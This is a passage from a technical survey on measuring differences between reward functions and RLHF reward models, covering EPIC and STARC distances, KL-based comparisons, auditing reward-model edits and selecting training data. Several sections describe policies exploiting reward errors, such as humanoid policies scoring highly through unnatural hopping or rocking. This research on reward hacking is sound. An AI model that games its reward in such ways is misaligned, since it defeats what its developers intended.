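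Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of these comparisons because value-adjusted levelling needs a value function. Calculating one is iterative and can take as much computation as some methods of finding an optimal policy, and these distances are meant to avoid that computation. The objection has some merit, since the Reacher estimates show how inaccurate the result may be when the value function is learned. But evaluating a fixed policy is easier than finding a good one, and the same recorded episodes can be reused for many rewards. SRRD needs no value function, but it ignores only shaping and scale, so it can assign a positive distance to rewards that differ by redistribution.

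### Distance from a reference reward and benchmark scores

Researchers now use EPIC to report on the quality of learned rewards. In *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that reward an agent when an image of its situation matches a written goal. They did this without reward labels, for example by making mirror-image situations earn similar rewards. The EPIC distance from the true reward fell in all four environments. The largest drop was from 0.43 to 0.28, and the smallest was from 0.34 to 0.31. Policies also learned faster with the fine-tuned rewards. But with only four environments, and both measures improving in each, the results cannot show whether one measure predicts the other.

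*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested this link on a larger scale. It studies systems in which a language model writes reward code, a policy is trained on it, and the language model revises the code based on the results. The EPIC analysis covered four such systems on ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark and four movement tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each system ran for five rounds with ten random seeds. The study measured the distance from each round's best reward to the *reference reward*, which was supplied with the task but hidden from the language model.

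The written rewards were much closer to the reference than random rewards were. On the arm tasks, their average distances were about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. On the movement tasks, they were 0.3 to 0.45, compared with 0.74. Revision did not generally bring the written rewards closer to the reference. On the arm tasks, the distance fell significantly between the first and last rounds in 1 of 40 combinations of system and task, and it rose in 10.

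Distance also did not predict how well the trained policies performed. Its rank correlation with the benchmark score was −0.08 on the arm tasks and +0.08 on the movement tasks, though it reached ±0.4 on individual tasks.

This is probably partly because EPIC ignores shaping, which affects how fast a policy learns, and the policies had limited training. A reward given only for success and a well-shaped version of it have a distance of 0, yet a short training run may succeed with the shaped version and fail with the original. Many of the terms the language model adds to a reward, such as one for getting closer to an object, are meant to help the policy learn.

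The benchmark score and the reference reward also measure different things. On the arm tasks, the score is the share of episodes in which the arm succeeds at least once, while the reference reward gives credit for reaching, grasping and placing at every step. Two rewards could lead the arm to succeed equally often but still rank other behaviour differently.

The choice of coverage distribution may matter too. The study took 1,024 steps from a policy already competent at the task. This resembles the expert coverage under which Mirage looked almost identical to the true reward. A policy still in training spends much of its time in states that a competent policy rarely visits, and reward errors in those states would hardly affect the measured distance.

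Most of the average distances lay between 0.2 and 0.45. These are much harder to tell apart than the distances in the maze, where EPIC separated rewards at 0.1 or less from others at 0.4 or more. The regret bound does not help in the middle of the scale, since in the two-state room it already no longer ruled out any level of regret at a distance of 0.19.

Even a perfect measure of distance from the reference reward would not show whether a reward captures what people want. In the same study, 9 of 67 policies trained to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and human raters judged the movement of all 9 unnatural. Two simple hand-written policies, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place, earned about as much.

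## Comparing reward models meant for fine-tuning

A team choosing between two reward models for fine-tuning wants to know how different the resulting language models will be. EPIC and STARC don't measure this, because they treat rewards that differ only in scale as identical. Under KL-regularised fine-tuning with a fixed $\beta$ and reference policy, prompt offsets are the only differences that leave the resulting policy unchanged, so a suitable measure should ignore them and detect every other difference.

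### What the common measures ignore

Most benchmarks report ranking accuracy, the share of cases in which a reward model scores the better response higher. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the model scores one correct response and three incorrect ones, and is counted as right if the correct one scores highest, so random guessing would get about 25%. Applying an increasing function to the rewards, even a different one for each prompt, leaves this accuracy unchanged. It also doesn't depend on how the model ranks the three incorrect responses relative to each other.

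Another 102 prompts have several correct answers, such as the colours of the rainbow. For these, the score also depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose a model gives "red" 3, "green" 1 and a wrong answer 0. The ranking is right, but at $\beta$ = 1 fine-tuning multiplies the odds of "red" against "green" by 7.4, and the odds of "green" against the wrong answer by only 2.7. The score penalises this pattern, but offsets and positive scaling still don't affect it.

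Adding a constant to every reward on one prompt doesn't change the fine-tuned policy, but it can change the correlation between two reward models when rewards from different prompts are pooled. Suppose one model gives A, B and C their usual rewards of 0, 1 and 2 on two equally common prompts, and another gives the same rewards plus 10 on the second prompt. Both lead to the same fine-tuned policy, but their correlation is only 0.15 when responses are drawn from the reference policy. Now suppose both models add 10 on the second prompt, but one starts from rewards of 0, -1 and -2 instead. Their correlation is 0.95, although they rank every pair of responses to the same prompt in opposite order. Subtracting each prompt's average reward before computing the correlation fixes both problems.

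Even within a single prompt, accuracy and correlation predict the fine-tuned policy poorly. The table compares the original rewards of the three-response example with edited versions. The correlation weights responses by their reference probabilities. The last two columns give the KL divergence between the two fine-tuned policies at $\beta$ = 1, in nats (units of the natural logarithm).

| Change to the rewards | Pairs in the same order | Correlation | KL(original ‖ edited) | KL(edited ‖ original) |
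|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 5 to all | 3 of 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Double all | 3 of 3 | 1 | 0.235 | 0.179 |
| Raise B to 1.9 | 3 of 3 | 0.91 | 0.092 | 0.098 |
| Raise C to 10 | 3 of 3 | 0.89 | 3.131 | 0.634 |
| Lower B to −3 | 2 of 3 | 0.18 | 0.830 | 0.308 |

Accuracy does not detect three of the four changes that alter the policy. Correlation, like any distance that ignores scale, does not detect the doubling. Correlation also gives nearly the same value for raising B and raising C, although raising C moves the policy at least six times as far.

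Mean squared error has the opposite problem. Under the reference policy, it is 25 when 5 is added to every reward, which leaves the fine-tuned policy unchanged, but 1.1 when every reward is doubled, which changes the policy.

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* gives an extreme example of a reward model that ranks responses accurately but leads to a useless policy. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 1 billion parameters to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. The reward was $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so the optimal fine-tuned policy at the same $\beta$ is the trained model itself. This model ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly but generated no correct cycles. The paper proves that a model can score every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one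 while raising the total probability of correct responses by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If that probability starts at one in a billion, it can remain negligible even when the margin is clear.

Applying an increasing map to the reward may change the fine-tuned policy less when $\beta$ is small. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that, for a family of reward transformations, the divergence between the resulting policies shrinks in proportion to $\beta$, but this can't hold for every increasing map. If the reference policy's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the policies for a reward and its double stay about 0.31 nats apart as $\beta$ goes to zero.

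*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) standardises the scores of two reward models and compares their distributions. This can reveal differences among the highest scores, which influence training most and which a comparison of averages would miss. But standardising removes differences in scale, and the distributions can match even if the models give high scores to different responses.

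### A measure that matches the objective

The closed form of the optimum leads directly to a better measure. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the optimal policies for rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, with the same $\beta$ and reference policy. For one prompt, define

$$d(y) = \frac{r_1(y) - r_2(y)}{\beta}.$$

Dividing one optimum by the other and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_1(y)}{\pi_2(y)} = d(y) - \log\frac{Z_1}{Z_2}, \qquad \frac{Z_1}{Z_2} = \sum_y \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r_2(y)/\beta}}{Z_2}\,e^{d(y)} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_2}\big[e^{d}\big].$$

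Averaging the logarithm over responses from $\pi_1$ then gives the divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_2) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}[d] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_2}\big[e^{d}\big].$$

To compare the original rewards with their doubles, we set $d$ to 0, −1 and −2 for A, B and C. The mean of $d$ under the first policy is −1.350. The mean of $e^d$ under the second policy is 0.205, and its logarithm is −1.586. Subtracting this logarithm from the first mean gives the 0.235 in the table.

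Adding a constant $c$ to $r_1$ on one prompt raises both terms by $c/\beta$, so the constant cancels. The divergence is zero only if $d$ is the same for every response the reference policy can give, which is exactly when the two fine-tuned policies are identical. For a set of prompts, we average the divergences.

The range of $d$ within a prompt limits how far any probability can move. The logarithm of the mean of $e^d$ must lie between the smallest and largest values of $d$, so

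$$\left|\log\frac{\pi_1(y)}{\pi_2(y)}\right| \le \max d - \min d.$$

In the doubling example, the range is 2 and the largest actual change is 1.586, for response A. The bound depends strongly on $\beta$. If the differences between two reward models span only 0.1 on some prompt, then at $\beta$ = 0.05 the range of $d$ is again 2, so a response could become up to 7.4 times as likely.

The range also bounds the divergence itself. Let $\pi_t$ be the policy proportional to $\pi_2 e^{td}$, which moves from $\pi_2$ to $\pi_1$ as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. Differentiating $\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_2}[e^{td}]$ twice with respect to $t$ gives the variance of $d$ under $\pi_t$, and from this

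$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_2) = \int_0^1 t\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(d)\,dt \;\le\; \frac{(\max d - \min d)^2}{8},$$

because a quantity's variance is at most a quarter of its squared range. The bound is 0.5 for the doubled rewards. For small differences the divergence is about half the variance of $d$ under the fine-tuned policy. Squared error is therefore a reasonable measure after all, provided we remove each prompt's offset and sample responses from the fine-tuned policy instead of the reference policy.

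The divergence also measures regret. By the identity derived with the closed form, training on $r_1$ when $r_2$ is the right reward loses exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi_2)$ on the regularised objective. The loss is 0.235 for training on the original rewards when the doubled ones are right, and 0.179 for the reverse mistake.

*On the connection between Bregman divergence and value* (O'Donoghue, 2022) proves the same identity for tasks with many steps, using the average divergence over the states the policy visits. In the two-state room, the divergence between the soft-optimal policies for the original and doubled rewards is 0.083 in each state. Dividing by $1-\gamma$ = 0.1 gives a loss of 0.83 if the doubled reward is the right one.

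Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, start from the same expression and bound it by the reward error under the reference policy. In the notation used here (their $\beta$ is the reciprocal of this one),

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_2) \le \frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{\beta}\,\Big(\sqrt{C_1} + \sqrt{C_2}\Big), \qquad C_i = \sum_y \frac{\pi_i(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

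where $\varepsilon$ is an average squared error that gives extra weight to large errors. The coverage terms $C_i$ are large when a fine-tuned policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely gives. For the doubled rewards the bound is about 5.0, against a true value of 0.235. Offsets do not cancel in $\varepsilon$, so anyone who uses the bound should first remove them.

### Why reference samples can mislead

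In principle, a team could estimate the divergence before fine-tuning by sampling responses from the reference policy and weighting each one by $e^{r/\beta}$. However, a response too rare to appear in the sample may still dominate the fine-tuned policy.

Suppose the correct reward is 0 for every response, and a learned reward is the same except that it assigns 20 to one response with a reference probability of one in a million. At $\beta$ = 1, the fine-tuned policy gives that response 99.8% of the time, and the true divergence is 13.8 nats. But a sample of 10,000 responses from the reference policy has a 99% chance of not including that response, in which case the estimated divergence is exactly zero.

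The same example shows that a low average error does not guarantee low regret, even with a KL penalty. The learned reward's mean absolute error under the reference policy is only 0.00002. An error of 13.8 on the bad response would be enough to give it half the probability. If the response were a thousand times rarer, the error would need to be only 50% larger (20.7), and the average error would be far smaller. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes this kind of failure to changes in the policy's responses during training, and shows that the standard method may not reach an optimal policy even with unlimited training data. It proposes retraining the reward model partway through, reweighting the existing data to resemble the current policy's responses.

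Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that such reweighting needs roughly $e^D$ samples, where $D$ is the KL divergence of the target distribution from the sampling distribution. This is about a million for the 13.8 nats above. It would be 22,000 for each prompt at 10 nats and 485 million at 20. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) applies the result to rare events and notes that one term in the error bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving that term takes 16 times as many samples.

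A team that has already trained a policy on $r_1$ can do better, because the formula also has a version that needs samples from $\pi_1$ alone:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_2) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}[d] + \log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}\big[e^{-d}\big].$$

The estimate needs only a modest sample if the two rewards lead to similar policies. It can still fail if $r_2$ gives a very high score to a response that $\pi_1$ almost never produces. It also assumes that training reached the optimum for $r_1$, which real training only approximates.

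### Fixed β or matched divergence

One way to compare two reward models is to fine-tune a policy with each, keeping $\beta$ fixed and leaving both rewards on their original scales. This shows what will happen if a team puts a new reward model into an existing pipeline and changes nothing else, so the result includes the effect of any difference in scale.

Alternatively, the team can adjust $\beta$ separately for each reward model until both policies have the same KL divergence from the reference policy. This shows which reward model produces the policy with more true reward at that divergence. Under this comparison, doubling a reward model's outputs doesn't change its result.

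The two protocols can favour different reward models. Let the true rewards of A, B and C be 0, 1 and 2. One reward model gives 0, 0.3 and 0.6, which are proportional to the true rewards but smaller. The other gives 0, 1.9 and 2.

| Comparison | True reward after training on 0, 0.3, 0.6 | True reward after training on 0, 1.9, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both at $\beta$ = 1 | 0.89 | 1.25 |
| Both at a divergence of 0.316 | 1.34 | 1.25 |

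At a fixed $\beta$, the small-scale model does worse than the model with rewards of 0, 1.9 and 2 because it barely changes the policy. When its $\beta$ is lowered to about 0.3, it reaches the same divergence as the other model and does better, so it is the better choice unless the team can't retune $\beta$.

Matching divergence is already common in practice. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) mentions that teams often adjust $\beta$ during training to hold the divergence near a target. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes well-known 2023 plots by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of reward against divergence for reward models of several sizes. The gap between the policy's scores from the reward model used in training and from a held-out one measures how far the policy has exploited errors in the first model.

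Comparing runs after the same number of training steps conflates how fast a method learns with how much performance it gains for a given divergence. In *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model learned maths from either its own fresh responses or a mix of fresh and stored ones. The model improved more slowly per step with the mix, but performance plotted against divergence followed the same curve for both methods.

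A small divergence can still change the average score a lot. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to 1% adds only 0.08 nats, but if the reward model mistakenly scores that response at 1,000, the average score rises by about 10. *Catastrophic Goodhart* concludes that a KL penalty does not solve this problem when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Both protocols need a separate judge of quality because neither the divergence nor the training reward will reveal such an error.

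Teams that train with GRPO should standardise both rewards in the same way before comparing them, because their original scales never reach the optimiser.

### How well offline scores predict training

Accuracy predicts best-of-$n$ results well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 responses on seven sets of tasks, and the models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their benchmark scores. This makes sense because applying an increasing function to the reward changes neither a model's accuracy nor which response it picks.

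The benchmark distinguished poor reward models for fine-tuning from decent ones, but it did not show which decent ones were good. Malik and colleagues used each of 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO at $\beta$ = 0.05. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar performance, as long as they suited the language model. Those built from a different base model than the language model did much worse, including some with top benchmark scores. The gap persisted when $\beta$ was lowered to 0.0325. That change is equivalent to multiplying every reward by about 1.5, so larger differences in reward scale could still be part of the cause.

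*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* shows the same contrast between the two uses in a smaller test. Among the reward models it compared, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, a variant of it and one with Gaussian noise did about equally well in best-of-$n$ sampling. In PPO training, results with the variant and the Gaussian model quickly got worse as the policy exploited the models' errors.

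Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, tried to improve on accuracy with a measure they call *harm-aware accuracy*. It doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if all the worse responses score below the starting model's average reward, because training generally makes such responses less likely. They trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, and used a separate reward model as the true reward.

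Adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards, or multiplying them by a positive constant, doesn't change harm-aware accuracy. Other increasing transformations can change it, because the average depends on the sizes of the rewards. In the running example, raising C's reward to 10 lifts the average from 0.7 to 2.3. B is then below average, so wrongly ranking it above a better response would no longer count as an error. Under a KL penalty, errors that the metric doesn't count still have some effect. For example, if a bad response scores 0.5 and a good one 0.2, fine-tuning at $\beta$ = 1 multiplies the odds of the bad one against the good one by 1.35.

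The new score usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing a reward model by it usually lost less true reward. But its rank correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving more weight to responses the language model was likely to produce did not consistently help.

Shang and colleagues also give a reason why no comparison of optimal policies can fully predict training. Suppose there is no KL penalty, and the best response has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all others have −1. If the initial policy rarely produces the best response, training first concentrates on the mediocre one and can stall there arbitrarily long. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 avoids this delay. The effect also appeared when a model had to satisfy two formatting constraints, one much easier than the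 other. Giving half the reward for each constraint could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only full success could teach it both.

Other benchmarks show similarly weak links between accuracy and training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with results after training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a rank correlation with PPO results of 0.37 for its own benchmark, and 0.03 and 0.14 for two alternatives. These values are consistent with a ranking of only six reward models, in which case even 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

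*R-Align* (2026) finds a much stronger predictor of training results for reward models that write out their reasons before judging. Accuracy alone had correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 with those results, while a score that also assessed the written reasons reached 0.947 on one of the benchmarks. The reward models' accuracies on that benchmark all lay between 73% and 76%, a range too narrow for accuracy to predict much. The high correlation suggests that models with nearly equal accuracy can still differ in ways that matter for training, but the result needs testing on a wider range of reward models.

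## Auditing a change to a reward model

Suppose a team has fine-tuned a language model with one reward model and wants to know whether switching to a newer version could change the fine-tuned policy. The team can often find out by comparing the two reward models' scores directly, but not from benchmark accuracy. The procedure below follows from the theory and is not an established protocol. In that theory, only prompt offsets leave the policy unchanged at a fixed $\beta$ and reference policy.

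1. Collect several responses to each prompt and score every response with both models.
2. For each model, subtract its average score on the prompt. This removes any prompt offset.
3. Fit one slope $k$ to the centred scores from all prompts, so that the new scores are as close as possible to $k$ times the old ones.
4. Inspect the residuals, the parts of the new scores that the slope does not explain.

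With $\tilde r$ for a centred score, the least-squares slope and the residuals are

$$k = \frac{\sum \tilde r_{\text{old}}\,\tilde r_{\text{new}}}{\sum \tilde r_{\text{old}}^{\,2}}, \qquad e = \tilde r_{\text{new}} - k\,\tilde r_{\text{old}}.$$

If every residual is zero and $k$ is 1, the two models differ only by offsets, at least on these responses. If the residuals are zero but $k$ is some other positive number, multiplying $\beta$ by $k$ restores the old policy. Any other result means that adjusting $\beta$ cannot restore the old policy.

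The table applies this to the running example, where A, B and C have old rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta = 1$. Each response counts once in the fit.

| New rewards | Slope | Residuals | Policy at $\beta$ = 1 | Policy with $\beta$ multiplied by the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 |
| 7, 9, 11 | 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.037, 0.163, 0.801 | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 |
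| 0, 1, 10 | 5 | 1.33, −2.67, 1.33 | 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.9997 | 0.213, 0.156, 0.630 |

In the last row, raising $\beta$ to 5 reduces the new policy's divergence from the old policy from 0.63 nats to 0.05, but B is still only about half as likely as before. No value of $\beta$ removes the difference, because the gap from B to C is now nine times the gap from A to B, and $\beta$ rescales both gaps by the same factor.

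The slope in the last row also depends on how often each response appears in the sample. It is 4.4 with the reference policy's frequencies and 5.7 with those of the old fine-tuned policy. In the first two rows, the slope stays the same for any sample, so a slope that differs between samples is a sign of a real change.

A slope that differs between prompts also leaves residuals. Suppose the new model keeps the rewards 0, 1 and 2 on one prompt but doubles them to 0, 2 and 4 on another. The global slope is 1.5. With $\beta$ raised to 1.5, the policy gives C 41% of the time on the first prompt and 64% on the second, compared with 53% on both under the old rewards. Fitting each prompt separately reveals the cause, and the team could then give each prompt its own $\beta$. Letting $\beta$ vary between responses as well would not fix every residual. Matrenok and colleagues point out that for graded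 rewards, putting a $\beta$ that varies by response into the ordinary objective does not produce the intended optimum.

Teams that use GRPO should first divide each mean-centered score by the reward model's standard deviation on that prompt. The rewards 7, 9 and 11 then match the old ones, so $\beta$ needs no change. Slopes that differ between prompts also become harmless. The rewards 0, 1 and 10 still differ from the old ones, since they become −0.82, −0.59 and 1.41 instead of −1.22, 0 and 1.22.

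### Predicting which behaviours will change

A residual shows that the policy can change but not how, for example whether its answers will become longer or more cautious. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) addresses this question with the closest published version of the check. A team samples about 16 responses per prompt from the current policy and scores them with both reward models. Within each prompt, it then computes the covariance between the difference in scores and each behaviour of interest, such as length, formatting or refusals.

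The closed-form optimum shows why this works for small changes. Let $f(y)$ measure some behaviour of a response. If the current policy is optimal for the old reward, then to first order

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[f] \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{old}}\big(f,\; r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}\big).$$

A constant offset does not affect the prediction, because adding a constant to one variable does not change its covariance with another. If B's reward rises from 1 to 1.9, the formula predicts that B's probability will rise by 0.19, close to the actual 0.21. But if C's reward rises from 2 to 10, it predicts that C's probability will rise by 1.99, which is impossible. For a large edit, even the predicted direction can be wrong. If the rewards change to 0, 8 and 10, the formula predicts that B's probability will rise by 0.21, but it falls from 0.29 to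 0.17.

An exact formula exists for any size of edit. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that fine-tuning on a reward $r$ moves the average of any other reward $r'$ by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r'] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r'] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(r',\; \frac{e^{r/\beta}}{Z}\right).$$

A team can estimate the right-hand side from the reference model's responses alone, and can replace $r'$ with a measure of behaviour. Fine-tuning on rewards of 0, 1 and 10 raises the average old reward by 1.30, compared with 0.65 for fine-tuning on the old reward. The gain is larger because the new policy almost always answers C, but that policy also diverges much more from the reference policy. The estimate is unreliable if the fine-tuned policy often gives responses that are rare in the sample.

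Both formulas describe optimal policies, which training may not reach. In tests on safety and summarisation, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that PPO, GRPO and direct preference optimisation all gained substantially less reward than the theoretical maximum at the same divergence. Best-of-$n$ sampling came close to that maximum.

Short training runs can also rank edits wrongly. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* reports that 30-step runs misranked edits that lowered the reward for something the policy already did a lot, while real upgrades kept their ranking. The paper recommends tracking the divergence from the starting policy during training and recomputing the covariance at a checkpoint. It also fits the changes in formatting at three values of the KL coefficient $\beta$ by adding a constant to $\beta$, as though training itself imposed an extra penalty.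 If that holds more widely, doubling $\beta$ would only partly offset doubling the rewards.

### Responses outside the sample

A sample of 16 responses per prompt has an 85% chance of missing a response that the policy gives 1% of the time. Fine-tuning may make that response common, much as a policy trained on the Mirage reward went where the expert never did. The team should also score responses from the policy trained on the old reward and, if possible, from a policy trained on the new one. A change made in code avoids this problem. If the training script adds a constant for each prompt, every possible response to that prompt gets the same offset.

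In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) show how far reward models can diverge on data unlike their training data. For each of three tasks and three model sizes, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. Each set of 25 had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data; the largest models, for example, averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet on both summaries and dialogue, two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. As the policy was fine-tuned on the summaries, the models increasingly disagreed on how to rank its responses, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

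A change to the reward can have unexpected effects even when its form is fully known. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model using GRPO and subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward. They trained four models at each of three penalty strengths, including zero. The table compares the average results with no penalty and with the strongest penalty.

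| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expresses | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a team that looked only at length and multiple-choice scores would have considered the penalty a success. In the audit, the difference between the old and new reward scores would depend only on length. The team would discover the loss of accuracy only by checking the fine-tuned model's answers.

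Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a fixed evaluation set cannot rule out such side effects, even if it includes the true reward of every response. They construct four cases that share the same reward model, correction, $\beta$ and evaluation data and differ only in the reference policy. The correction works as intended in one case, works but strengthens a second bias in another, and lowers the true reward in the other two. Every score computed from the evaluation data is the same in all four. The constructed cases don't show how often this happens in practice.

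Measuring several behaviours under the policies trained on the old and new rewards distinguishes the four cases, though it can't detect a shift to a behaviour nobody measured. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed included these measurements.

For an agent that uses tools, a residual may be harmless for now because it only moves reward between a tool's possible outcomes. It becomes a real change if the tool starts to fail more or less often.

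### When a harmless change does harm

A change that does not affect fine-tuning on one reward model may still matter when a team uses the scores in another way. The table shows the effect of adding a prompt-dependent offset to one reward model's scores and the effect of doubling them.

| Use of the scores | Prompt offset | Doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of several responses to one prompt | No effect | No effect |
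| Fine-tuning on this reward alone, at a fixed $\beta$ | No effect | Changes the policy |
| Fine-tuning on a sum or average of several rewards | No effect | Changes the balance between rewards |
| Fine-tuning on the minimum or median of several rewards | Can change the policy | Can change the policy |
| Accepting responses above a fixed score | Can change the selection | Can change the selection |
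| Keeping the top 30% of responses across prompts | Can change the selection | No effect |

When a team adds rewards together, adjusting $\beta$ cannot undo a change in the scale of one of them. Suppose responses A, B and C score 0, 1 and 2 for helpfulness and 3, 0 and 0 for brevity. The sums are 3, 1 and 2, so A is best. If the helpfulness scores double, the sums become 3, 2 and 4, and C is best. No value of $\beta$ makes A best again. An offset in either reward adds the same offset to the sum, unless the team passes each reward through a non-linear function first.

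Averaging an *ensemble*, a group of reward models that score the same response, works like a sum. Some teams take the minimum or median instead, so that one model's mistaken high score counts for less. Adding a constant to one model's rewards can then change which response is best. Suppose one model gives responses A, B and C rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and another gives them 1, 2 and 0. The minimums are 0, 1 and 0, so B is best. If retraining adds 5 to each of the second model's rewards, the minimums become 0, 1 and 2. C is now best, because the second model's low score for C no longer has any effect.

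Since comparisons don't determine the reward models' offsets, Eisenstein and colleagues call the minimum and median of an ensemble's rewards meaningless unless training fixes the offsets. They add a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair, which pulls the pair's average towards zero. Even with the offsets fixed, an ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove this, and also that if the models' errors are unbiased, averaging more and more models approaches the result of training on the true reward.

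Fixed thresholds are the simplest case. If a team accepts responses that score above 2.5, it accepts none of the three under the old model and all of them under a version that adds 3 to every score.

### Selecting data across prompts

Teams also use reward models to pick training data from a large pool of responses to many prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measures how well reward models do this. Its main test uses 378 prompts from the HelpSteer dataset, each with four responses that people rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. A reward model scores all the responses, and the test reports the average human rating of the 30% with the highest scores.

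They then subtracted from each score the average score of 12 other responses that two small language models had written to the same prompt. This *reference centering* is a pure prompt offset, so it preserves every ranking within a prompt, but it lowered the average rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six reward models. Selecting by raw score had given average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection and 3.73 for the best possible selection.

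Centering replaced 23% to 50% of the selected responses. The new responses had average ratings of 2.65 to 2.92, compared with 3.15 to 3.31 for the ones they replaced. Some prompts had better responses than others, and centering removed that information. Selection also got worse at every other share tested, from 10% to 70%, and with two Claude models as judges. On a test of instruction following, the share of selected responses that met all the instructions fell by 6 to 11 percentage points. On news summaries, quality fell for five of the six models, and clearly for four of them.

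The offsets contain useful information even though comparisons within a prompt leave them undetermined. A network has to give every prompt some offset, and that offset depends on what the network has learned about good responses in general. On HelpSteer, the reward models' average scores for the prompts had correlations of 0.40 to 0.58 with the average human ratings. The correlations fell to between −0.03 and 0.15 when one generic instruction replaced every prompt.

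A second experiment tested whether training can improve the offsets. If a reward model learns from ratings by minimising squared error, the loss for the $n$ responses to one prompt splits into two parts:

$$\frac1n\sum_j (r_j - h_j)^2 = \frac1n\sum_j (e_j - \bar e)^2 + (\bar r - \bar h)^2,$$

where $h_j$ is the human rating, $e_j = r_j - h_j$ is the error and a bar marks an average over the responses. The first part ignores prompt offsets, and the second ties the average reward to the average rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained models on 5,239 prompts under three conditions: with both parts, with the average ratings shuffled between prompts, and without the second part. Everything else was the same, and each condition had five random seeds. The table gives results on 1,123 new prompts.

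| Second part of the loss | 0.6 billion parameters: average rating of top 30% | 0.6 billion: pairs ranked correctly | 1.7 billion parameters: average rating of top 30% | 1.7 billion: pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct averages | 3.30 | 73.4% | 3.35 | 75.3% |
| Shuffled averages | 3.18 | 73.7% | 3.23 | 74.7% |
| Left out | 3.20 | 74.2% | 3.23 | 76.1% |

The correct averages gave the best selection with every seed, although the models trained without the second part ranked responses to the same prompt slightly better. In a similar experiment with pairs of responses, the larger model trained on correct averages selected responses that people had rated 0.18 points higher than those a Bradley–Terry model selected.

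Fixed thresholds worked poorly across datasets. For five of the six existing reward models, a threshold that kept 30% of responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 46% to 60% in the related HelpSteer2 dataset.

Better selection has not yet led to a better language model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned one model on data selected by raw scores and another on data selected by centred scores, and found no difference between them. Each won only about half of its comparisons with the starting model. The judges often changed their verdict when the two answers swapped order, so the test could easily have missed a difference.

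### Testing a reward model with altered inputs

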